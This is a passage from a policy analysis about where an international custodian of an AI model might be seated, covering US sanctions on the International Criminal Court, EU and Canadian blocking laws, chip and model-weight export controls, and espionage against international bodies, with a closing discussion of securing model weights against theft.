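|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Karim Khan, the prosecutor | No general licence |
| June 2025 | Four judges | July 8, 2025 |
| August 2025 | Two judges and both deputy prosecutors | September 19, 2025 |
| December 2025 | Two judges | January 17, 2026 |
| August 2026 | Tomoko Akane, the court's president, and Abdoulaye Seye, a senior trial lawyer | September 17, 2026 |
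| October 2026 | The court itself | April 7, 2027 |

Under the same order, the United States listed Francesca Albanese, a UN human rights expert, and three Palestinian human rights groups. These four and the 13 people from the court make up the State Department's count of 17 "persons", as reported in *October 9, 2026* (2026) on the blog Mr. Sanctions.

Just Security points out that when the United States listed the court's president in August 2026, it condemned the court as an institution, whereas it had justified its earlier listings of eight judges by objecting to particular cases. OFAC's *General License No. 12* (2026), issued that month, gave companies 30 days to end their dealings with Akane and Seye. Any money the companies owed either person had to go into a blocked account, which earns interest but which the owner cannot use.

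The sanctions on the court itself followed on October 9. Quell (2026) reported in *‘Piece by piece’* that Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to ban transactions with "this rogue court". OFAC issued four more licences the same day. Legal 500's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2026) explains that one lets the court pay salaries, insurance and utilities, collect its members' contributions and wind down contracts until April 7, 2027. Others cover pensions, telecommunications, cloud services and business software.

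The listing took effect at once and froze any assets the court had in the United States or that Americans held for it. Diplomats in The Hague have taken some comfort from the six-month delay, but the court is operating under permissions that the Treasury could withdraw before April.

### Cards, email and American staff

The effects on the individuals reached well beyond the United States. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge, lost the use of her credit cards immediately after her listing in August 2025, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday. An e-book she had bought disappeared from her device, and Amazon's voice assistant stopped responding to her. A licence gave companies until September 19 to wind up their dealings with her, but it could not make them keep serving her until then. European bank cards are especially exposed because most run on the networks of Visa or Mastercard,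 both American companies, even when the bank is Dutch and the purchase is in euros.

Karim Khan lost his bank accounts in Britain and his American visa. The officials' families cannot enter the United States either, so the daughters of Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, a Peruvian judge, can no longer attend work conferences there. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge, told *Le Monde* in November 2025 that the American booking site Expedia had cancelled his reservation at a hotel in France. Nazhat Shameem Khan, a deputy prosecutor, said she can never be sure whether a card has failed because of a glitch or the sanctions.

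Accounts of what happened to the prosecutor's email conflict. The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's official address, after which he moved to Proton Mail in Switzerland. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had stopped the account, saying its actions "did not in any way involve the cessation of services to the ICC", according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. Both statements may be true, because Smith was talking about services to the court and the Associated Press about one man's address. Microsoft has also said that it was in contact with the court throughout the process that led to his disconnection, which leaves open who switched the account off. If the court did, it was for fear that everyone else there would lose their email too.

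American sanctions bind American citizens wherever they live, including the court's American employees. Courthouse News' *Sanctions and survival* cites Associated Press reporting that these employees were warned they could be arrested if they travelled home. An insider told Courthouse News that some colleagues backed away from the Palestine and Afghanistan cases, and that others, especially those with family or money in the United States, left the court.

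### How sanctions on one person spread

Suppose the United States sanctioned only the hypothetical custodian's director. American firms and citizens could no longer provide the director with money, goods or services, but they could still legally deal with the custodian. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that sanctions extend automatically only to entities that sanctioned people own by half or more. The custodian would be exempt because it is a nonprofit and has no owners.

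If OFAC listed the director but not the custodian, contracts would be the first problem, because OFAC's guidance warns Americans against entering contracts that a listed person signs on behalf of an unlisted organization. A deputy could sign instead, but the custodian's American engineers would still work for the director, and preparing a report for the director might count as providing a prohibited service. The custodian would have to ask a lawyer about each such task, or take its Americans off any work that the director sees.

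Next, the custodian's bank in Berlin would notice. The bank is German, but it probably settles dollar payments through New York, and American law can punish a foreigner who causes an American bank to break sanctions. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty to moving money for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. The United States can also put a foreign company on the list for giving "material support" to somebody already there, which is the kind of secondary sanction foreign firms fear most. A nonprofit's current account earns a bank very little, so a compliance officer has good reason to delay the custodian's payments, ask for more documents and perhaps close the account, even though no law requires it.

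Late payments would then affect suppliers who had never thought about sanctions. A cooling company that has waited two months for its money may ask for cash in advance. Its insurer may ask why it has a client with a sanctioned director. Partners can also withdraw without being prompted by a bank. Some non-governmental organizations cut all ties with the court, and one told its members not to reply to the court's messages.

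Each new listing makes it harder for outsiders to know what is still legal. Benjamin Thorne, a criminal law scholar at the University of Reading, says a "web of sanctions" could eventually have a similar effect to sanctioning the court itself. The sanctions had not had that effect by early 2026, when 11 people were on the list. Thorne told Justice Info that they had slowed the prosecutor's office in the first months but had not stopped its investigations. The court also took custody of former Philippine president Rodrigo Duterte in 2025. So a custodian could probably keep working for a year or more after the United States sanctioned a few of its managers, though it would lose some staff and partners.

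Sanctions on the whole custodian would be much worse. American sanctions law exempts "information or informational materials", so an American scientist could still read what the custodian had published. But OFAC's rules exclude from this exemption any material that does not yet exist at the time of the transaction, such as an answer to a new question. Americans therefore could not use the predictor without a Treasury licence. The custodian also could not count on licences like the court's, which cover cloud services and business software, because a government that wanted to stop a predictor would be unlikely to license the chips it ran on.

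### The court's search for other software

Herman von Hebel, who became the court's registrar, or head of administration, in 2013, told Justice Info that nobody discussed the nationality of its technology suppliers at the time. The member states didn't want the budget to grow, and the court wanted to get rid of paper. By 2018, three of its five most widely used programs came from Microsoft. The prosecutor's office later put its evidence on a platform from Relativity, a Chicago company, under a five-year, $2.5 million contract signed in 2022. The office stores electronic evidence with eVault, a company headquartered in Boston.

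In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft Office with OpenDesk, an open-source package from a German public company. Anyone can run and modify open-source software, so no supplier can withdraw it. But the court was still using Microsoft some months later, and Justice Info could not establish how far the change had gone. Word processors are also easy to replace, because several products do the job. It is much harder to move years of evidence to a new platform without losing a file or the record of who has handled it.

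A custodian's dependence on its suppliers would be harder to escape than the court's. OpenDesk exists because thousands of offices need a word processor, but only a handful of companies make chips that can run a large predictor. Switching to a different make of chip would also require the custodian's engineers to rewrite and retest much of their code, including the code for the guardrail.

### What the Netherlands and the European Union did

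As the host, the Netherlands spoke to the court's suppliers to "prevent overcompliance", which is when companies go further than the sanctions require. This takes little effort and may have preserved some contracts. But a minister who explains to a bank what the law permits still cannot promise to pay an American fine.

The European Union has a stronger tool, its blocking statute of 1996, which forbids people and companies in the EU to comply with the foreign laws listed in its annex. In *Defending Justice* (2025), Al-Haq, one of the three Palestinian groups that the United States later sanctioned, describes how the EU could add Trump's order to that annex. If the EU did so, a Dutch bank that closed the court's account because of the order would be breaking European law.

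The European Commission has so far declined to take this step. Its spokespeople said in October 2026 that it was not ready to use the statute and had set no date. In November Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, called the statute a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). The Dutch foreign minister has called it the "nuclear option". On December 4 Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, again gave no clear answer and said there was still room for diplomacy, according to Anadolu's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*. He also mentioned a recent notice about EU companies continuing to serve the court.

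The delay is a problem for companies. The court's registrar, Osvaldo Zavala Giler, complained that a "lack of clarity" in Brussels was leaving them uncertain (Faggionato (2026), *A top ICC official urges the European Commission to act*). Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, argues that the Commission should act before the main licence expires. That seems necessary for the statute to be useful, because a company deciding in January whether to renew a contract in April needs to know which law its decision would break.

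But the statute's record is poor. The EU updated it in August 2018 to protect trade with Iran after the United States had left the nuclear agreement. Large European companies such as Total and Maersk pulled out of Iran anyway, and SWIFT cut off some Iranian banks that November. A German company that violates the statute risks a fine of up to €500,000, which is trivial compared with losing its American business. It can also claim that it left for commercial reasons. The court is a more sympathetic and much smaller client than Iran, so European firms might comply more often this time, but their incentives are the same.

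Amnesty International USA's *EU* (2026) suggests giving the court access to the European Central Bank and other public banking. This looks more promising because the United States would find it far harder to threaten a central bank than a commercial one. The court could then hold its money safely and send it in euros, but its staff and suppliers would still need ordinary banks willing to receive the payments.

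Canada has its own blocking law, the Foreign Extraterritorial Measures Act, which it has used against the American embargo on Cuba. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian stores took Cuban-made pyjamas off their shelves, then put them back after the government began to investigate. That was a small case, and Canada's largest banks all have big businesses in the United States, so a custodian in Montréal should expect them to be at least as cautious as Dutch ones. Switzerland has no general law that forbids companies to follow foreign sanctions. In either country, the custodian should ask the government before signing a lease whether the central bank or another public bank would hold its accounts in a crisis, and any promise to do so should be written into the host agreement.

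American courts offer another remedy, but it is uncertain. In May 2026 a federal judge ordered the government to take Albanese off the sanctions list, and an appeals court suspended the order nine days later, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. By the end of the month she was reportedly back on the list. Three International Criminal Court judges sued in June, and Human Rights Watch (2026) and three other organizations filed a separate suit in August. A foreign custodian would have a weak case because the US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no free-speech rights under the US Constitution. Its American users would have a stronger case.

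### American rules on foreign-made chips

The United States can also stop a custodian's work through export controls, which cover many products that have never been in the United States. Most of the best AI processors are made in Taiwan, but under the foreign direct product rule, American law can still govern them if their makers used certain American design software or manufacturing machines, as practically all makers of advanced chips do. A separate rule can cover a foreign-made server if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually a quarter.

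In 2020, the US Commerce Department extended the foreign direct product rule to chips designed by the Chinese company Huawei, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei that September. No Taiwanese law required this, but TSMC could not have run its factories without American machines and software.

In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which for a few months ranked possible seats by their access to advanced chips. Canada, Germany and 16 other partners were in the top group, which could buy the chips with few restrictions. Switzerland was in a middle group of more than 100 countries, each limited by default to roughly 50,000 chips through 2027, though some approved companies could exceed the limit. Switzerland's national supercomputer, Alps, has more than 10,000 such chips, so a custodian with a similar machine would have used about a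 fifth of the country's allowance.

Neutrality does not seem to be what kept Switzerland out of the top group, since neutral Ireland was in it while Poland, a NATO member, was in the middle one. Washington seems to have judged countries by how far it trusted them to keep chips from reaching China, though it never explained each choice in detail. In May 2025, two days before most of the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. A custodian that had chosen Montréal over Geneva for easier access to chips would have lost that advantage within four months.

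The older controls of 2022 and 2023 remained in force. They require licences for advanced chips going to China and more than 40 other countries, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. The 2023 list of countries did not include Canada or Switzerland. But the US government has revised its chip rules almost every year, so the custodian's lawyers should check them before each large purchase.

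### Controls on the model itself

The Diffusion Rule was also the first general American control on model weights. It covered unpublished weights of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about what 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips can do in three months. It could also apply to some weights that foreign companies had trained abroad on controlled chips. If the rule had remained in place, the invented custodian might have needed an American licence to send a backup of its predictor from Montréal to Geneva.

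The government could still restrict models after that rule ended. The order that made Anthropic block foreign users was an export control directive, and the company suspended two models in response, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The government could act without the weights leaving the country, so a custodian cannot assume that it is safe because it keeps its weights at home and sends out only answers.

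A custodian's exposure depends heavily on where its predictor came from. American technology can remain under American rules after it leaves the United States, so a custodian that received its predictor from a laboratory in California might need the US government's permission to share it with its own Berlin office. These rules can also treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner as exporting it to that person's country, so a Chinese engineer in Montréal might need a licence to work on the predictor. A custodian that trained its own predictor would be in a much stronger position, though American rules could still apply to its chips.

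China can also cut off supplies. In October 2025 it announced licence requirements for foreign-made goods containing even tiny amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, metals that chip factories and their machines depend on. It suspended the rules a few weeks later as part of a trade truce with the United States.

### What RISC-V gained by moving to Switzerland

A custodian with American roots might hope to escape these risks by incorporating elsewhere, as the foundation behind RISC-V did. RISC-V is a free standard for the basic instructions that a processor understands, and companies all over the world design chips around it. The foundation that maintained it began in Delaware in 2015. In 2019, after the United States restricted trade with Huawei, the IEEE, an engineering association based in New York, briefly barred Huawei's employees from reviewing papers for its journals. RISC-V's foundation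 had faced no such restriction, but its foreign members were uneasy. In November 2019 the foundation announced that it would move, and by March 2020 it was a Swiss association called RISC-V International.

The move changed which law governed the association. An organization incorporated in Delaware counts as American under US sanctions rules, so it must not deal with anyone on the sanctions list. US rules don't require this of a Swiss association, as long as its dealings involve no Americans or American goods. The US government also lost the power it has over a domestic corporation's directors and records. Both changes matter for a body that wants to serve Chinese and American members equally.

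But many of RISC-V's members and engineers are American, and they remained subject to US law after the association moved to Switzerland. In 2023 several members of Congress, including then-Senator Rubio, urged the Biden administration to act against China's use of the standard. One proposal would have required Americans to get an export licence before working with Chinese organizations on RISC-V. Such a rule would have divided the membership despite the association's Swiss seat, because it would have applied to the Americans directly.

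RISC-V publishes its standard, and American export controls generally do not apply to published technology. A custodian lacks this defence because it exists to keep its weights secret. The invented custodian has been Canadian from the start, so it already has the main benefit of RISC-V's move to Switzerland, and reincorporating there would give it little more protection from the American government.

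### SESAME and the dues from Iran

An institution can also lose funding because a member state is under sanctions, even if the institution and its host are not. SESAME, a research centre in Jordan modelled on CERN, uses intense light to study materials and molecules. Its members include Iran, Israel, Egypt and Turkey. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey each agreed to contribute $5 million toward construction. Sanctions held up Iran's contribution by cutting its banks off from the international system. SESAME still opened in 2017, with help from other donors.

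Sanctions will also cause problems for a custodian that wants to be neutral and charges every country for access. It could not easily collect fees from a laboratory whose bank is under sanctions, and serving the laboratory for free might break the host's law, since hosts impose sanctions too (even Switzerland has adopted most of the EU's sanctions on Russia). The custodian should not rely on dues from the states most likely to face sanctions. It could let a member contribute equipment or staff instead, but only after checking that the sanctions allow it.

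### Preparing for a cut-off

The custodian's list of second suppliers should record the country whose law governs each one. AMD could replace Nvidia as a source of processors after a fire or a strike, but not under American sanctions, because both companies are American. Huawei is Chinese, but in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that using its Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could violate American export controls. No second supplier of processors would currently be safe from both the United States and China, so the custodian has to rely on spares. For email, office software, payroll and storage, it has alternatives and should already be using them.

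A custodian should hold reserves in the currencies it uses to pay its bills. The invented custodian pays wages in Canadian dollars and euros, so it needs reserves in both, held in at least two banks in different countries. Payments in US dollars from a Swiss bank would still depend on American banks. Reuters reported in September 2025 that the court had paid its staff in advance for the rest of the year. A custodian could do the same at short notice if its bank had already agreed to the procedure.

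For each dependence, the custodian should then work out how many months it could continue after a complete cut-off. Suppose it has 2,000 processors, needs 1,600 to serve its users, and keeps another 80 as spares. If ten fail each month, it can run for four years and lose 480 before the service suffers. That failure rate, 6% a year, is close to what Meta's figures for training Llama 3 in 2024 imply. The other figures in the table are invented, but the pattern is probably common.

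| Dependence | Position on the day of the cut-off | Time until the service suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Staff logins and email | One American cloud account | Days |
| Software for the chips | Annual licence, due for renewal | 3 months |
| Wages, electricity and rent | C$36 million in reserve, C$4 million a month in costs | 9 months |
| Processors | 80 spares, 400 more than needed, 10 failures a month | 48 months |

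This custodian could run for only a few days, even though it has four years' supply of chips. Moving the logins to its own servers would cost little and extend that to three months. A licence without an expiry date would extend it to nine months, if the supplier would sell one and the software kept working without contact with the supplier. Raising more money would make sense only after both changes, and buying more spare chips would be a waste until the financial reserve had grown to several times its current size.

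A nine-month reserve would have outlasted the first American sanctions on the court. The United States listed Khan's predecessor, Fatou Bensouda, in September 2020 and removed her the following April, after Joe Biden became president. Khan has now been on the list for 22 months. A two-year reserve would cover both cases so far and give the custodian time to replace most of its software, but at these costs it would need C$96 million. The custodian could test the cheaper preparations every year by switching off all its American services for a weekend and seeing what stops working.

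## Testing a seat against espionage

A custodian may not notice the theft of its weights, though it learns within days if a bank or supplier has cut it off. The best evidence of how well a host can prevent such a theft comes from international bodies that spies have attacked, most of which are in The Hague or Geneva.

### What a spy would take

Stolen weights would save a thief the cost of training a predictor, so they are worth most to a state that cannot build an equally good one itself. A state that can build one, such as the United States, may care more about the query logs.

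A breach at two American agencies in November 2026 shows why such logs are valuable. Hackers got into a system that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to analyse public information such as news and satellite images. It was unclear who was responsible or what they had obtained, according to Associated Press' *An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (2026). Starks (2026), in *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI*, quotes a security adviser who said the raw material was not secret but the analysts' searches would reveal American "intelligence priorities and blind spots". A custodian's logs would reveal just as much about its users.

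Even when dangerous answers are withheld, a thief can use a very large collection of ordinary ones to help train an imitation of the model. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had used output from OpenAI's models in this way.

Spies also recruit staff, who can keep supplying information for years. In December 2020 the AIVD (2020), the Dutch civilian intelligence service, exposed a Russian intelligence officer accredited as a diplomat at the embassy in The Hague. He had built a network of sources among current and former employees of Dutch high-tech companies and paid some of them. His interests included artificial intelligence.

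### Russian officers in The Hague

On April 13, 2018, Dutch military intelligence caught four officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). They had set up equipment nearby and were preparing to break into the organization's networks, according to ASDNews' *Netherlands Defence Intelligence and Security Service disrupts Russian cyber operation targeting OPCW* (2018). The day before, the OPCW had confirmed Britain's findings about the nerve agent that poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England.

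The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted* credits the AIVD and British services with helping. The Netherlands put the four men on a plane to Moscow and published the case that October. Russia denied any wrongdoing. Free Malaysia Today's *Dutch ‘thwart’ Russia cyber attack on chemical weapons watchdog* (2018) reports that the men's laptop contained searches for a laboratory in Spiez, Switzerland. The laboratory tests samples for the OPCW, so a custodian that shares sensitive answers with partner laboratories should expect spies to target them too.

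A seat in Canada did not protect the World Anti-Doping Agency from the same service. In 2016 GRU hackers broke into the Montréal agency's records and published athletes' medical details. Canada publicly blamed the GRU in 2018.

In the next Russian operation in The Hague, a GRU officer named Sergey Cherkasov posed as a Brazilian called Viktor Muller Ferreira and obtained an internship at the International Criminal Court, which was investigating possible Russian war crimes in Ukraine. He had already earned a master's degree in Washington under the false name. The AIVD (2022) warned the Dutch immigration service, which refused him entry in April 2022 and sent him back to Brazil on the first flight. As an intern he would have had access to the court's building and computer systems, and could have looked for colleagues to recruit.

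Hackers then broke into the court's network in September 2023. The ICC (2023) called this a sophisticated attack "with the objective of espionage" and said it could not confirm who was responsible. JURIST's *Netherlands dispatch* (2025) reports that Dutch intelligence services did attribute the attack. The Netherlands helped the court respond and opened a criminal investigation. In late June 2025, during the week of a NATO summit in The Hague, the court detected a second sophisticated attack, which the ICC (2025) said it had contained.

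The Dutch services stopped both operations that required a Russian officer to be in the country, but the 2023 hack succeeded. A host can deport an intern or search a car, but the people behind an internet attack may never come within reach of its police. Published cases probably overstate the host's success, because nobody can count the spies it missed.

The host may also not want to pay the full cost of good protection. The Netherlands won the right to host a special tribunal on Russia's aggression against Ukraine, then began asking for extra money to guard it against Russian spies, according to Intelligence Online's *Face aux risques d'espionnage russe, La Haye fait monter la facture* (2026).

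### Seventy days inside the Red Cross servers

Intruders can go unnoticed for weeks. Hackers entered the servers of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) on November 9, 2021, and the ICRC did not establish this until January 18, 2022. The hackers had access to data on more than 515,000 people whom at least 60 national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had tried to help, including prisoners, missing persons and their families. A private company in Switzerland hosted the servers, but the hackers targeted the ICRC's servers, not the company, according to a correction in the ICRC's *Sophisticated cyber-attack targets Red Cross Red Crescent data on 500,000 people* (2022).

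The committee had encrypted the data, but the hackers posed as legitimate users, for whom the system decrypted it. They had also written code specifically for these servers, which suggests a well-funded group. Even so, they got in because the committee had not installed a security update in time. The ICRC (2022) presumes they copied the data, although as of that June it knew of none that had been published or sold.

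Seventy days is fairly quick by industry standards, as IBM put the average for 2021 at 212 days. It would be far too slow for a custodian, because a thief could copy two terabytes of weights over an ordinary office connection of one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours.

The committee has refused to speculate about who did it, and offered to talk confidentially with whoever was responsible. This fits its practice of dealing with every side in a conflict. A custodian with users in Shanghai and Boston would have a similar reason not to accuse China or the United States. Its host could make the accusation instead, as the Netherlands did in 2018. But a host that belongs to an alliance will probably accuse a rival more readily than an ally.

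### Spying by friendly states

The Netherlands faced this test when Israel was accused of spying on the International Criminal Court in The Hague. *Surveillance and interference* (Abraham and Rapoport, 2024) alleges that senior Israeli officials oversaw a nine-year operation to surveil the court and Palestinian rights groups in order to thwart a war crimes investigation. Israel denied the allegations. *The Guardian*, which took part in the journalistic investigation, reported that Israel could intercept the court's calls with Palestinians through the Palestinian phone network, without touching the court's own devices. A custodian has the same weakness, since a state can read a scientist's query on the scientist's own computer.

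Dutch officials raised the matter with the Israeli ambassador, a milder response than the press conference they had held about the four Russians. Verfassungsblog (2024) reports that a complaint about the interference went to Dutch prosecutors, and argues that the Netherlands, as the court's host, urgently needed to use its criminal law.

The invented custodian's hosts have spied on international bodies or reportedly helped others to spy. In November 2015 *Der Spiegel* reported that Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had monitored the Red Cross committee in Geneva. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that foreigners abroad also have privacy rights against the BND, and parliament then tightened the law, but the service may still spy on foreign organizations under certain conditions. Citing documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the Canadian broadcaster CBC reported in 2013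 that the American National Security Agency (NSA) ran a surveillance operation during the 2010 G8 and G20 summits in Canada. According to the documents, the NSA coordinated its plans with its Canadian partner.

Canada's membership in the Five Eyes makes such cooperation easy. Canadian law forbids the electronic spy agency, the Communications Security Establishment, to direct its activities at anyone in Canada. The ban does not bind the NSA, and it doesn't settle what happens to information that the Canadian agency picks up while helping to defend the custodian's network. The five governments are often said to refrain from spying on one another, but it is unclear whether this informal understanding would cover an independent institution with Chinese staff.

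### Crypto AG and what Switzerland knew

Choosing a neutral host avoids the Five Eyes but does not necessarily prevent espionage. Crypto AG, a company near Zug in Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, many of which trusted it partly because it was Swiss. From 1970 the CIA and the BND secretly owned the company and had it sell some customers machines with encryption weak enough to break. The BND left at the end of 1993, and the CIA stayed until 2018. Journalists revealed the full story in February 2020.

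The GPDel, the Swiss parliamentary committee that oversees intelligence, then investigated what Switzerland had known. Its *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) explains that the Swiss foreign intelligence service learned in autumn 1993 that foreign services owned the firm and that it exported machines with weak encryption. The Swiss service let this continue and collected technical details and customer lists so that it could break the encryption too. Later it secured this knowledge with the Americans' consent. The GPDel concluded that the Swiss authorities shared responsibility for what the company did.

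Hardly anyone else in the Swiss government knew. Federal police investigated the firm in 1994 and 1995, after Iran had jailed one of its salesmen, Hans Bühler, for nine months. They had to give up without finding out who owned it, because the intelligence service did not tell them. The service also kept its findings from the then defence minister, and no defence minister heard of the operation until 2019. In 2017 the director of the successor agency was offered clear information about Crypto AG but declined to accept it in writing.

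The GPDel's legal finding matters more to a custodian than the history. A foreign service that used a Swiss company to spy on other countries might be committing a crime in Switzerland, but under the rules in force in 2020, the operation would be lawful if it were run jointly with the Swiss service. The GPDel also noted that foreign services may want Swiss companies as cover because other states trust a neutral country. If Swiss officers discovered an American agent among the custodian's engineers in Geneva, they could expel the agent, or say nothing and ask the American service for a share of the logs.

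The Federal Council (Bundesrat) replied in *Fall Crypto AG* (2021) that it saw no breach of the 1907 Hague convention on neutrality and that foreign governments had hardly reacted. In December 2020, prosecutors had dropped a criminal case over the company's exports. The Federal Council did agree that the intelligence service should have told its political superiors, and it promised criteria for deciding which operations ministers must hear about or approve. Such criteria would put an elected government in charge of the next operation, but the targeted organization would still get no warning.

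Unlike Crypto AG, a custodian would have a public board, and if its host agreement banned cyber interference, Switzerland would break a promise by taking part in it. Switzerland deserves some credit for its inquiry into Crypto AG, in which a parliamentary committee obtained the secret files and published much of what it found. But the inquiry came 27 years after the Swiss intelligence service learned the truth, and only after journalists had obtained a CIA history of the operation.

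### Protection against a top state attacker

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels for measuring how well a developer protects a model. Each level is intended to stop a stronger attacker than the one below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
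| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

A custodian would need level five if a great power badly wanted its weights. In 2024 the RAND researchers thought that nobody could yet reach that level and that doing so would take at least five years and help from national security agencies. The measures they describe include isolating the machines that hold the weights, guarding them around the clock, letting very few people near them, and checking hardware for tampering.

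Attackers have also become stronger since RAND published its levels. Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI was letting small groups run hacking campaigns that once required a state. The numbers of attackers in the table may therefore be too high, and a custodian that built to level three to keep out criminals might need level four.

Isolation is awkward for an institution that answers questions from all over the world. But answers are tiny compared with weights, so the custodian can limit how much data leaves the building. If it gave 10,000 answers a day, averaging 10 kilobytes each, it would need to send only 100 megabytes a day. At that limit, leaking two terabytes of weights would take 20,000 days, or nearly 55 years. If a thief first compressed the model to a quarter of its size, making it somewhat less accurate, the theft would still take almost 14 years.

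This limit would not stop an engineer from walking out with a drive in a pocket. It also does not protect the answers and logs, because a withheld answer is no larger than any other. The simplest defence for those is to store less of them. A custodian might delete its logs after 90 days and never store the answers its guardrail blocks, although slow misuse would then be harder to spot.

### Whether a seat could supply it

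The United States has the most experience in building such defences, yet its agencies also lose secrets. In 2016 a CIA programmer stole much of the agency's collection of hacking tools, and the CIA did not notice until WikiLeaks began publishing the material about a year later. According to an internal review, the loss was up to 34 terabytes, and the agency might still not have known about it if a foreign state had taken the files and kept quiet. Starks lists three other recent intrusions, two at the FBI and one at the NSA.

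American protection would still be better than anything a nonprofit could arrange alone, but the people providing it would work for a government with strong reasons to spy on the institution. An agency responsible for knowing what Chinese laboratories are working on would find it hard to ignore a log of the questions those laboratories had asked. China's intelligence services would face the same temptation if the institution were in Shanghai.

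Canada has less use for the logs, and it can help defend the custodian's network. The Communications Security Establishment (CSE) already defends federal networks, and with a minister's authorization it can defend a private one that the minister has designated as important. However, the agency works daily with the NSA, its closest partner, and much of the expertise needed for level five is American. A custodian in Montréal would therefore have to decide how much of its network to open to CSE.

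Switzerland has even less motive, but its intelligence service is much smaller and has many foreign spies to watch. In 2023 the service estimated that at least a third of the roughly 220 staff at Russia's missions in Geneva and Bern were probably intelligence officers. Geneva attracts spies because many governments and international bodies have offices there. American officers come too, and Snowden worked there for the CIA under diplomatic cover.

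Allies also warn each other about espionage. British services helped the Dutch catch the GRU team, and a host outside NATO may hear about such an operation later or not at all. A neutral host can still get help, as Switzerland said it had worked with Dutch and British services to protect the Spiez laboratory. But the services most likely to warn Geneva about a Russian agent also used Crypto AG, and they would have little reason to warn Geneva about their own agents.

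Hardware is a problem for every small host. The GPDel argued that the Swiss government could properly control the security of its encryption equipment only if the supplier designed and built it in Switzerland. The Bundesrat replied that this was largely impractical, because the government could not inspect a company like Apple and only one Swiss-controlled company still sold encryption products. A custodian's processors are far more complicated than a cipher machine, and neither Switzerland nor Canada could realistically check them for a hidden flaw without foreign help.

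So neither small state could promise level five on its own. With generous funding, either could probably help a custodian reach level four, which would stop most thieves and force a great power to spend heavily. Canada looks better if the custodian mainly fears theft by Russia or China, because Canada's allies share warnings with it, and Switzerland looks somewhat better if the custodian mainly fears theft by the United States. If it mainly fears criminals and smaller states, the difference is slight, and good engineering will matter more than the seat.

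### Vetting staff from every country

A ban on certain nationalities would mostly exclude honest applicants and, as Cherkasov's case shows, would not keep out spies. A court that had refused all Russian interns would still have accepted him, because he posed as a Brazilian. The AIVD notes that officers like him take foreign identities to reach information that a Russian could not, and that such an identity usually takes years to build.

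An ordinary employer can check degrees and references, but a degree check would not have exposed Cherkasov, whose American degree was real. Only a state can check an applicant against intelligence files and border records or issue a security clearance. The background check for Canada's "secret" clearance normally covers the last ten years of an applicant's life. If the applicant spent those years in Shanghai or Tehran, Canadian officials may have no one reliable to ask.

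The custodian might also have trouble getting its staff screened at all. Canada screens private employees mainly when a government contract requires it, and a defence contract would open the custodian's other records to inspection. Switzerland likewise screens the staff of companies that do sensitive work for the state. The custodian should therefore ask for a host agreement that provides screening without requiring it to become a contractor.

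NATO and the European Union solve the problem by having each member state clear its own citizens. This works among allies but would not work for a custodian with Chinese and American engineers. A Chinese clearance would certify an engineer's loyalty to Beijing rather than to the custodian, and Beijing would have the same objection to an American clearance.

Even a friendly state's security clearance does not guarantee that its holder won't spy. Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval officer with a top-secret clearance, sold Five Eyes intelligence to the GRU for more than four years before his arrest in 2012. A closer parallel is Canada's high-security microbiology laboratory in Winnipeg, which removed two cleared scientists in 2019. According to documents released in 2024, Canada's security service concluded that one of them had hidden her work with Chinese institutions and intentionally passed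 scientific knowledge and materials to China. Neither scientist had been criminally charged when the documents were released.

Clearances also give the host a say over who works at the custodian. If Ottawa refused every Chinese applicant on secret evidence, the custodian could not tell whether Ottawa was being cautious or discriminating, and its users in Shanghai would assume discrimination. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of this problem by limiting membership at first to European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. It suggests separate tiers to protect sensitive technology if membership later widens. That is a sensible plan for a European laboratory, but a custodian that adopted it would give up serving all countries on equal terms.

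The OPCW manages with an international staff by giving each person confidential information only when their work requires it. Staff must also sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. The agreements will not deter a GRU officer, but restricting access reduces what such an officer could take.

Limiting how many employees can copy the weights, and requiring two of them to act together, can reduce the risk from spies. Suppose each of 200 employees has a 2% chance of secretly working for a state. If every employee can copy the weights alone, the chance that at least one is a spy is about 98%. If only ten can, it falls to 18%. If copying takes two of those ten acting together, the chance that at least two of them are spies is below 2%. The real risk would be higher, because a state would try to get its recruits into those ten jobs and might place two.

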